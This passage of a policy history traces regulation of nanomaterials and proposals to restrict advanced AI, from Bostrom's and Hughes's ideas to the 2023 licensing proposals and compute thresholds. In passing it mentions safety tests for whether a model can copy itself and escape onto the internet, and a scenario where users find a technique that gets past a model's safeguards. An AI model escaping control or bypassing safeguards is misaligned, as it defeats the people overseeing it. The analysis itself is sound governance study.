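Congress, by contrast, supported nanotechnology research. In May 2003, four months after *The Big Down*, the House of Representatives voted to spend $2.36 billion on nanotechnology over three years. The final law that December, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

The 2003 Act ordered the federal programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme also had to seek the public's views, for example through citizens' panels. This met a small part of the demand for a public assessment of the technology, but the assessors belonged to the programme that promoted it. Erwin Chargaff had criticised the same arrangement when the National Institutes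 of Health wrote the rules for recombinant DNA. The Act did not require any company to test, report or delay anything.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for advice. In July 2004 they published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, written by a group chaired by the engineer Ann Dowling. They found no case for a moratorium on making nanomaterials, in laboratories or commercially, but they agreed with the campaigners that some substances were probably more toxic as nanoparticles and that regulation had gaps.

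The academies improved on the ETC Group's position mainly by distinguishing free nanoparticles from fixed ones. A nanotube inside a plastic bumper is fixed, whereas iron nanoparticles pumped into polluted groundwater are free. The academies recommended avoiding the release of free manufactured nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible until more was known. They wanted factories and laboratories to treat these particles as if they were hazardous and keep them out of waste. They also wanted the government to prohibit using them to clean up pollution until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

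This last recommendation was effectively a moratorium. It covered one use and gave a reason for the restriction and a condition for ending it, much as Kurzweil thought restrictions should. The academies also recommended that regulators treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, that independent scientists assess nanoparticle ingredients before they went into consumer products, and that product labels list those ingredients.

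The academies dealt with gray goo in an annex to their report. They had found no evidence that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on nearer problems. The ETC Group had come to a similar view. Its statement *Nanotech* (2004), released three weeks before the academies' report, called gray goo a red herring. The group was more worried about "green goo", by which it meant engineered organisms designed to act on their own in the environment.

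The British government did not turn the recommendation on pollution clean-up into a statutory ban. In 2006 it started a scheme under which companies could volunteer information about their nanomaterials, and received only about a dozen submissions in two years.

### Notices and reports under US chemicals law

The United States also tried a voluntary scheme, in which the EPA invited companies from January 2008 to describe the nanomaterials they made and what they knew about the risks. A year later the agency estimated that companies had left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The Foresight Guidelines had similarly relied on companies volunteering, and this result suggests that few might have followed them if they had covered an existing industry.

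The binding rules come from the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law that Forrest had used as a model for his regulator of assemblers. Anyone who wants to manufacture a chemical not on the EPA's inventory must notify the agency at least 90 days in advance. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, they must also wait for the EPA to decide about the risk, which makes the process close to licensing.

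In 2008 the EPA decided that particle size alone does not make a substance a new chemical. Titanium dioxide was already on the inventory, so a company could make nanoparticles of it without filing a notice. Carbon nanotubes have a different molecular structure from graphite, so each new type could require a notice. The agency has used these notices to impose conditions, such as requiring nanotube makers to give workers gloves and respirators and to pay for a 90-day inhalation study in rats. By 2017 it had reviewed more than 160 notices for nanoscale materials.

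For nanotube makers, this meets much of the July 2002 demand, because a new material has to wait for an assessment. It does not address the ETC Group's main complaint, that regulators ignored how a familiar substance changes when it is made very small.

In January 2017 the EPA issued a rule that partly filled this gap. Companies had to file a one-time report on existing chemicals that they made or processed as nanomaterials with new properties, describing the quantity, the uses, the likely exposure of workers and any safety data they already had. For a new nanoscale form, they generally had to report 135 days before they began making or processing it, but they did not have to do any tests or wait for approval.

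The rule also exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million, so a company the size of Nanophase in 2000 would not have had to report. Nanophase, one of the ETC Group's main examples, produced 200 tonnes of nanomaterials that year on revenue of $4.3 million.

### Berkeley's ordinance

In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American authority to write a rule specifically for nanoparticles, when its council amended the city's law on hazardous materials. Businesses that made or used manufactured nanoparticles had to tell the city what they knew about the particles' toxicity and how they would handle, monitor, contain and dispose of them. The ordinance covered particles with at least one dimension under 100 nanometres.

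A small company that coated lenses, for example, would have had to write down whether anyone had tested its powder and what would happen if a worker spilled it. If nobody had tested the powder, the company could say so and carry on. The ordinance came closest to the laboratory demand of April 2003 because it made people think about safe handling before an accident, but it did not stop work in the meantime. The city also had little authority over the University of California and the nearby federal laboratory, which did much of the local research.

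Elsewhere, laboratories mostly received advice. The International Organization for Standardization issued guidance on handling nanomaterials in 2008, and the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published the final version of its own in 2009. The ETC Group's proposed laboratory moratorium could have ended at about that time if it had required only scientific agreement on "best practices", but the group also wanted governments to adopt them, and most of this guidance was voluntary.

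### European rules for cosmetics, food and chemicals

The European Union went further with products. Under its cosmetics regulation of 2009, most of which applied from July 2013, companies had to put the word "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial on the ingredients list. They also had to notify the European Commission six months before selling most products that contained one. If the Commission had doubts about a nanomaterial's safety, it could ask its scientific committee for an opinion and then restrict or ban the material.

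Sunscreen ingredients need approval in advance. The Commission approved nanoscale titanium dioxide and zinc oxide in 2016, at up to 25 per cent of the product, but not in sprays that could reach the lungs. In 2024 it banned several other nanomaterials from cosmetics, including nanoscale gold, platinum and copper, after its scientists raised concerns. These rules resolved the campaign's complaint about sunscreens almost completely, ten years after the campaign made it. In July 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the six-month notice as part of a plan to simplify chemicals law.

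Food is subject to stricter rules. A company that wants to use an engineered nanomaterial as a new food must obtain authorisation, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses the evidence first. Food labels have also had to identify engineered nanomaterials since December 2014. The ETC Group wanted roughly these rules in November 2004, but it also wanted foods already on sale that contained such materials to be withdrawn first.

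The European Union did ban one such material, titanium dioxide, from food in 2022. Manufacturers had long used it as a whitener, and a substantial share of its particles are smaller than 100 nanometres. In 2003 Lyon told Reason that people who eat it simply produce white faeces. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. Canadian and Australian regulators looked at much the same evidence and left it on sale, so the ban reflects the European Union's lower tolerance for uncertainty as much as a discovery of harm.

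The broadest European law is REACH, which requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Since January 2020 they have had to describe each nanoscale form of a registered substance separately and show that people can use it safely. They can no longer test only the ordinary powder and assume that a nanoparticle is as safe as a larger particle of the same substance, an assumption the ETC Group had attacked in 2003. But a company that makes less than a tonne a year does not have to register, and many specialised nanomaterials are sold in much smaller amounts.

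All these rules depend on measuring particle size, which is difficult. In 2003 Robert Shull of the US standards institute said that laboratories used between five and ten methods, and that the results could differ by a factor of two. One laboratory might measure a particle at 80 nanometres and another at 160, so with a legal limit of 100, the choice of method would decide whether the rule applied.

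### The French register

France created a register to find out who had nanomaterials. From 2013, anyone who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanoparticle substance in a year had to declare it by the following 1 May, including public research laboratories. They had to state the substance's identity, quantity and uses, and name the professional customers who received it. The threshold was one ten-thousandth of the one in REACH, so the register could include a start-up that sold small amounts of nanotubes.

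Such a register lets officials trace a material that is later found to be dangerous, which would have been useful for asbestos. But it does not keep anything off the market, and its usefulness depends on the quality of the declarations. In 2020 the agency that ran the French register complained that much of the information was missing or unusable. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden set up their own registers. The European Commission decided against one for the whole Union and paid for a public website on nanomaterials instead.

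France also made the most ambitious attempt at the broad public assessment that the ETC Group had wanted. In 2009 and 2010 a national commission held public debates on nanotechnology around the country. Protesters disrupted several of them because they thought the government had already decided to go ahead and was holding the debates for show. They had a point, since the state was already paying to build large research centres, and the debates could hardly decide whether the technology should proceed.

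### No licence for molecular manufacturing

None of these rules created a licence for molecular manufacturing, and no government adopted the ETC Group's proposed ban on laboratory work on it. Regulators wrote the rules for powders, creams, foods and coatings, to address how much of a substance people might breathe, swallow or absorb. Toxicity tests don't measure the danger of an assembler, which comes from what it can build.

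Existing law might unintentionally cover assemblers, since they would be small enough to count as nanoparticles. But US chemicals law exempts small quantities that scientists make only for research, so a laboratory could probably build the first assembler without notifying the EPA. Forrest had wanted the strictest controls at that stage.

Weight thresholds work especially badly for machines that copy themselves. On Drexler's figures, a replicator made of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so it would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ of them to reach the French register's threshold of 100 grams. A population that started with one replicator and doubled every 1,000 seconds would reach that number after about 52 doublings, or 14 and a half hours. It would pass REACH's one-tonne threshold less than four hours later, but the owner would not have to declare it to the French register until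 the following May.

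## Scholarly proposals for restricting dangerous technologies, 2001 to 2022

While regulators wrote rules for sunscreens and food additives, a few scholars continued to study how to restrict self-replicating machines. Over two decades, much of this work moved from nanotechnology to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), first drafted in 2001, listed sudden disasters that could end intelligent life on Earth, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

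### Changing the order of arrival

Like Drexler, Bostrom thought that people would violate bans. He judged it probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent states and limited surveillance. He wrote that a ban that some people violate might be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for replicators that can survive in the wild.

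Bostrom also objected to blanket relinquishment even if it worked, because he counted a permanent halt to technology as an existential disaster. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and a permanent halt would curtail that potential.

He thought people had more control over when technologies arrive. He proposed differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, governments would pay for vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while trying to delay biological weapons.

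An example with invented dates shows how this could lower the risk. Suppose that somebody will be able to build a dangerous replicator in 2040, that a reliable defence will be ready in 2050, and that each year in between carries a 5 per cent chance that somebody releases the replicator.

| Policy | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2040 | 2050 | 10 | 40% |
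| Delay both by five years | 2045 | 2055 | 10 | 40% |
| Delay the threat by three years and speed up the defence by five | 2043 | 2045 | 2 | 10% |

A pause that delays both technologies equally postpones the disaster but makes it no less likely, unless people use the extra years to prepare. The third policy cuts the risk by three-quarters without giving up either technology. The Foresight group had argued that a ban with a small gap would fail, but under this policy an imperfect ban that holds for three years is useful if someone builds a defence in that time.

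Dangerous technologies are hard to tell from defensive ones in advance. Bostrom mentioned Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A funder could easily have classed the project as harmless pest control.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In the example above, a superintelligence that did ten years of defensive work in two would reduce the replicator risk from 40 to 10 per cent. Superintelligence would bring its own dangers, but he thought people would have to face those at some point anyway.

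That reasoning works only if waiting does not make AI much safer. Suppose that AI built early has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that ten more years of safety research would reduce this to 10 per cent. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 45 per cent with early AI (0.5 × 0.9) and 54 per cent with late AI (0.9 × 0.6).

Bostrom also accepted force as a last resort, which Drexler had rejected. In his scenario, a laboratory has just built an assembler, others will soon follow, and dangerous replicators look much easier to build than a defence. Responsible countries would temporarily restrict and closely monitor the use of assemblers. They would press other countries to join and, if persuasion failed, use force before anyone released a replicator. He thought the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked. Waiting until an assembler existed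 would prevent a war over a machine nobody had built, but the countries would still have to judge that attack was easier than defence before anyone had tried either.

### Stopping for the sake of meaning

While Bostrom compared chances of survival, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, whom Kurzweil had criticised before Congress, wanted to stop development even if everyone survived. In *Enough* (2003), McKibben warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology each threatened to take people past a point of no return, beyond which their lives might lose all meaning.

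Reason's hostile review, *Enough Already*, quoted McKibben's claim that technologies for engineering children were "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of". McKibben thought they would first take away parents' freedom and then that of every later generation. If half the parents at a school bought their children a better memory, for example, the other parents could refuse, but their children would fall behind, and the children with the better memory couldn't give it back. The Kirkus review of McKibben's book *Enough* described the related fear that engineered rich children would become a superspecies and leave the poor behind.

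According to a summary by the Center for Genetics and Society, McKibben thought the greatest danger came from enhancements that seem desirable, not from a future genetic dictatorship. None of the safeguards that Drexler, Forrest or the Foresight Institute had designed would help against this danger, because the technology would cause harm by working as intended.

Basing a restriction on what gives life meaning also makes it harder to justify. Almost everyone wants protection from a replicator that could consume the biosphere, but people disagree about what makes life meaningful. A government that banned memory enhancement for this reason would impose one view of meaning on people who hold another. McKibben's argument also applies less well to AI than to genetic engineering. A program that diagnoses cancer changes nobody's genes, so an argument against it would have to show how depending on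 machines makes life less meaningful.

### Hughes's global regulator

James Hughes of Trinity College in Connecticut accepted that the dangers Joy described were real but thought that governments could not and would not give up the technologies. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he argued that governments had never managed to completely prohibit a dangerous technology that also had good uses. Nuclear power and vaccine research had continued alongside efforts to control weapons. A complete ban on work with smallpox or anthrax would also stop people from developing vaccines against them.

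Hughes added that nature is dangerous too. New technologies might protect people from pandemics, asteroids and the effects of climate change, so giving them up could be riskier over several decades than continuing to develop them. This argument is stronger than Kurzweil's appeal to the lives that medicine might save, because it compares one risk of catastrophe with another.

Hughes wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories and trigger penalties, from economic sanctions to military force. Governments would have to create them before the threats appeared. His most practical example was the Harvard biologist George Church's proposal for controls on machines that make DNA. Each machine would carry an electronic locator and be designed not to make dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories and register them with an international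 authority. A targeted tax on companies would pay for research into safer designs and defences.

Hughes had less to offer on AI. He thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research, so regulators would have to monitor the world's computer networks for signs of a machine with a will of its own, but he did not say what those signs would be. Like Joy, he did not foresee the enormous data centres that the most capable systems would need.

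Hughes made a more important error in his history of biological weapons, where he wrote that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The country stayed in the treaty but rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections. The treaty's survival somewhat supports his case, but the rejection shows how hard it is to get the inspections his plan depends on.

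Hughes dismissed relinquishment as "quixotic", then admitted that people might say the same of the powerful international agencies he proposed. He had just described how the United Nations failed to compel Iraq, North Korea or Sudan to cooperate. Still, he argued that political change often surprises people, as the collapse of the Soviet Union had, and that there was no other choice. His plan would restrict scientists less than Joy's, because most research could continue, but it would require at least as much of governments.

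### A survey of ways to restrict AI

By the middle of the 2010s, scholars had proposed many ways of controlling AI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a long survey by Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, reviewed proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy treated regulating research and relinquishing the technology as separate groups of proposals.

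Review boards were the mildest form of regulation proposed. Universities already have boards that approve medical experiments on people, and Yampolskiy proposed similar ones for AI. A board that decided a project could lead to AGI might supervise it, limit its funding or ban it. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid any research posing an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan, Wilson's, was for a treaty that would create a body of experts. If the experts agreed there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, member states would have to regulate it or temporarily prohibit it.

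These plans answer some of the questions Joy left open, including who decides and what triggers a restriction. But the boards would need to recognise dangerous research. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported the objection that no clear line separates AGI from narrow AI, which does one kind of task. A team that improves a translation program, for example, might also be taking a step towards AGI. Drexler had made much the same objection in 1986.

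Any rule would also have to apply worldwide, since a single country that refused could cause the catastrophe. Some scholars therefore proposed international surveillance. Carl Shulman suggested that narrow AI could search wiretaps for secret AGI projects. An AI inspector could also read a country's secret files and report only whether it had broken a treaty. Governments have long refused arms inspections partly to protect unrelated secrets, and such an inspector would ease that problem, though the country would have to trust whoever built it.

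Sotala and Yampolskiy called large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and thought political opinion at the time was unlikely to support it for AGI alone. They noted that the amount of surveillance governments would need depends on how easily someone could build AGI in secret. Several writers thought this would be much easier than hiding a nuclear weapons programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that advanced research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Their reply has proved more accurate than Hughes's view of facilities.

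They also questioned whether anyone could apply differential development to AI. Better computer networks might help a dangerous AGI spread, or they might be harder to attack. Some people wanted to delay AGI until researchers knew which designs were safe. Others wanted to start early, while tools were primitive and progress would be slow, as Drexler had argued for nanotechnology in 1990.

Despite these problems, Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general and listed it among the most promising responses for the medium term. They considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, and governments had regulated many technologies internationally. Sotala and Yampolskiy admitted they did not know which kind of regulation would work best.

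Sotala and Yampolskiy were much more negative about relinquishment. Some scholars had considered outlawing AGI, either permanently or until society found a way to live with it. McKibben had cited China, which gave up ocean voyages in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s, as precedents for giving up a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that neither case lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They accepted that Western countries had given up the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but argued that these had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably lacks.

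Other proposals would restrict computer hardware. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, though he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought this could work. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in computing depends on a few expensive chip factories, which governments could regulate easily and nobody could build in secret.

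Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider any of these relinquishment proposals viable, because nobody had ever permanently given up a technology with as many uses as AGI. That is a good argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a temporary ban. Their rejection of relinquishment is also hard to separate from their support for another group of proposals, because the review boards in that group could impose complete bans. Branwen's proposal to limit hardware deserved a separate verdict, because an inspector can count chip factories without knowing where narrow AI ends and AGI begins. The difficulty of drawing that line was an objection to nearly every other proposal.

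### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom returned to the subject in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), this time without tying the danger to any one technology. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thought people had avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck. They have no way to put a ball back once they have drawn it.

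As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In this scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in 1933 and wants to keep it secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Confiscating all the glass would be no easier. Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge would have the same problem whenever the reason for a ban reveals the secret.

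Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
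- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

The glass-and-metal bomb illustrates one of the four kinds of vulnerability he describes. In another, powerful states gain a strong reason to attack, for example because whoever strikes first can destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. In a third, millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. The fourth is an unforeseen accident. American scientists expected a 1954 bomb test to yield about six megatons,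 but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. A similar mistake about whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere could have ended life on Earth.

Bostrom called it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

### What Bostrom thought could prevent devastation

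Bostrom still considered general relinquishment hopeless, but he supported giving up some narrow lines of work, much as Kurzweil had. His example was using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build in a small, hidden plant. He still favoured differential development, but said it cannot solve the problem if attack always remains easier than defence.

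Bostrom thought that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk of disaster by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose that 10,000 such people have access to a new weapon, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Persuading half of them to give up would prevent the disaster only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. That range covers about 0.3 of the four factors of ten, or 7.5 per cent of the possibilities.

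Bostrom concluded that a general solution would need two new powers. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. In a world of 7.7 billion, that would be over 7,700 people, and if each could destroy a city, civilisation would not survive.

Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" to show how far such policing might go. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI programs would interpret the recordings as they arrived. If a wearer seemed to be building a weapon, an officer would look at the video and could ask questions, send a drone or dispatch the police. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output. In 2002 he had hoped that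 superintelligence would help to build defences, but this system would need only software that can recognise what people are doing.

The second power is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have good reasons to cheat. Perfect policing at home would not make governments agree to limit carbon emissions, and it would not prevent a nuclear first strike, because the government that controls the police would be the attacker. Bostrom added that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to exist before anyone invented the weapon, because it would be too late to build one afterwards.

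### The danger in the remedy

One objection is that a worldwide surveillance system could itself cause a catastrophe. A dictator who controlled it could find every opponent, and under a world government they would have nowhere to flee. Harsh surveillance might also radicalise people, increasing the number who want to destroy civilisation.

Bostrom acknowledged "very serious potential downsides" but said almost nothing about them in his main argument, partly because they were already well known. He left a full weighing of costs and benefits to others. Part of his reply was that even people who distrust their government would presumably accept more surveillance if it were truly necessary to stop whole regions from being destroyed. As safeguards, his imaginary system blurs intimate images and hides faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and people watch the officers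 for abuse. He also suggested that designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used such a system.

These safeguards might stop a corrupt officer, but they would do much less against a government that controlled the officers, the software and the independent parties. The comparison of harms is also less favourable than Bostrom made it seem. He counts as devastation some disasters from which people could recover, such as the death of 15 per cent of the population. A world dictatorship that could intercept every bomb plot could also stop every revolt, so it might never end. That could be an existential disaster by the definition Bostrom gave in 2002.

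The case for such a system is therefore strongest if there is good evidence that a particular technology could kill nearly everyone, and much weaker if there is only a general suspicion that such a technology could be discovered. Bostrom's narrower proposals are easier to defend on present evidence. He suggested background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, licences for people who experiment with biology at home, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. These measures would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass and metal, but they would make an engineered virus harder to build, and they would not require everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

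## Proposals to license advanced AI and the laws that followed, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to license companies like his own. Four years earlier, Bostrom had suggested licences for people who experiment with biology at home. An open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause two months before Altman testified, but he wanted the work to continue under an agency that could refuse permission. By September, two senators, a group of researchers and Microsoft had also published licensing proposals.

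Congress has adopted none of the licensing proposals. American states and the European Union passed laws that require developers to disclose and manage risks, and China created something close to a licensing requirement for chatbots offered to the public.

### What the proposals of 2023 asked for

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day, and Altman briefly proposed three measures. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results.

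Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems such a law should cover. Altman said the easiest line to draw was the amount of computing power used in training, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt small companies, individual researchers and open-source models from licensing. He said the models of 2023 did not need a licence, but he wanted one for the more powerful systems he expected as companies approached artificial general intelligence.

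The other two witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new drugs, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and thought the law should regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that the same program can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses may not know which to expect. The law firm Pillsbury listed four senators, from both parties, who supported a federal agency at the hearing.

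Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper published the following week, endorsed Altman's call and proposed a second licence, for data centres. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security and check who its customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. It might also have to report any use of computing power large enough to be a major training run. Developers would find it much harder to hide a training run, because they would need a data centre willing to hide it too. The licence would also give Microsoft, which runs such data centres, a part in policing the rival developers who rent them.

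In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest account of what a licence could cover, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor endorsed every claim. They distinguished a licence to release a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one, which resembles the special certificate an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before it can fly. They thought a development licence might be necessary because someone could steal a model before its release and because companies use new models internally first. But they considered licensing justified only for the riskiest work, and possibly excessive for the models of 2023.

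Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing existing models as well as new ones. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, called for an independent body to license models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Developers would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents. People harmed by AI could have sued under the framework.

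The framework gave no measurable threshold and did not say when the licensing body should refuse or withdraw a licence. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* supported it despite these omissions. A year later, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, still listed it as proposed and not enacted.

### Counting computation

A compute threshold is the amount of arithmetic used in training above which a rule applies to a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from words or pieces of words called tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore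 about 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about one-sixteenth of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example and that several American laws and bills later used. The European Union set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
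|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Largest Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| An invented larger model | 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Drexler had objected in 1986 that no natural line separates dangerous AI research from ordinary computing. A compute threshold is not a natural line either, but a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and a regulator can check the figure. Inspectors can also look for the large number of chips needed to reach the threshold in a practical time. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 290 days on 10,000 specialised chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A secret laboratory with 100 of the same chips would need almost 80 years.

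A fixed threshold becomes less effective as developers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only a sixteenth as much, 6.25 × 10²⁴, after 32 months. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table could then match it while staying far below the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold sixteenfold, but the rule would then apply to many more developers. The calculation also leaves out computation after training, although a model can often solve harder problems if it runs longer on each one.

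The people who proposed compute thresholds knew about this. Altman told Ossoff that the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. Microsoft called computing power an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last, and wanted to start with it but move to measuring capabilities "in short order". Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as new models did better on standard tests. They also considered regulating only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe.

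A threshold based on capabilities is closer to the real concern, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained. Such a threshold therefore suits a licence to release a model better than a licence to train one.

### From application to withdrawal

Together, the four proposals supply most of the steps of a procedure, though none describes a complete one. Suppose a company wants to train the trillion-parameter model in the table. It calculates that training will take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold, so it notifies the regulator. The licensed data centre also reports the planned run, so the regulator does not depend on the company's honesty.

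The company then applies for a development licence. It has to show that it can protect the model from theft, that it keeps a register of safety incidents, and that it has assessed the risks of this training run. It may have trained smaller versions first to predict what the large one will be able to do. If the regulator is satisfied, training begins.

Training can take months, and developers usually save copies of the model along the way. They test some of these copies for dangerous abilities so that they can stop training early. Afterwards, their own staff and outside experts test whether the complete model can help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, and whether it reliably does what its users intend.

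The regulator's decision on release depends on the results. Anderljung and colleagues described four outcomes:

- A model with no serious risk, such as a chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions, needs no special restrictions.
- If the tests leave real uncertainty, the company releases the model but watches it closely for perhaps a year.
- A model that can help design vaccines, but also viruses that escape them, needs safeguards such as identity checks on users.
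- A model that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture without help stays unreleased, and the company considers deleting it.

Suppose this model can help design vaccines and gets a licence with conditions. The company repeats a shorter version of the risk assessment every three months, because users may discover abilities that the testers missed. In the second assessment, it finds that a new technique gets past the safeguards. It has to tighten the safeguards or take the model off its servers. If it refuses, the regulator can withdraw the licence.

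This resembles Forrest's 1989 plan for assemblers, which also called for advance notice, specialist review and stricter treatment of more dangerous products. Forrest also specified when most of the controls would end. None of the AI proposals included such a provision, although Anderljung and colleagues expected better defences to make some models less risky over time.

*Certified Safe* (2024) listed many people who had proposed some form of approval for advanced AI, including Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. But it found no earlier work that had both set out a detailed scheme and judged whether it would be feasible and effective.

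### Capture, open models and expertise

Critics pointed out that companies likely to get the first licences were asking for licensing. Fortune (2023) reported fears of "regulatory capture", in which large corporations shape the rules meant to restrain them. For example, a rule requiring every developer to employ 200 safety specialists would cost Microsoft little but might keep a small competitor out of the market.

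Supporters of licensing replied that a high compute threshold would exempt small companies, since any company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can probably afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller developers, regular rotation of officials, and a waiting period before former officials could work for the companies they had regulated. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules. These measures would reduce capture, but they would not stop a few licensed companies from gaining market power, a danger Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged.

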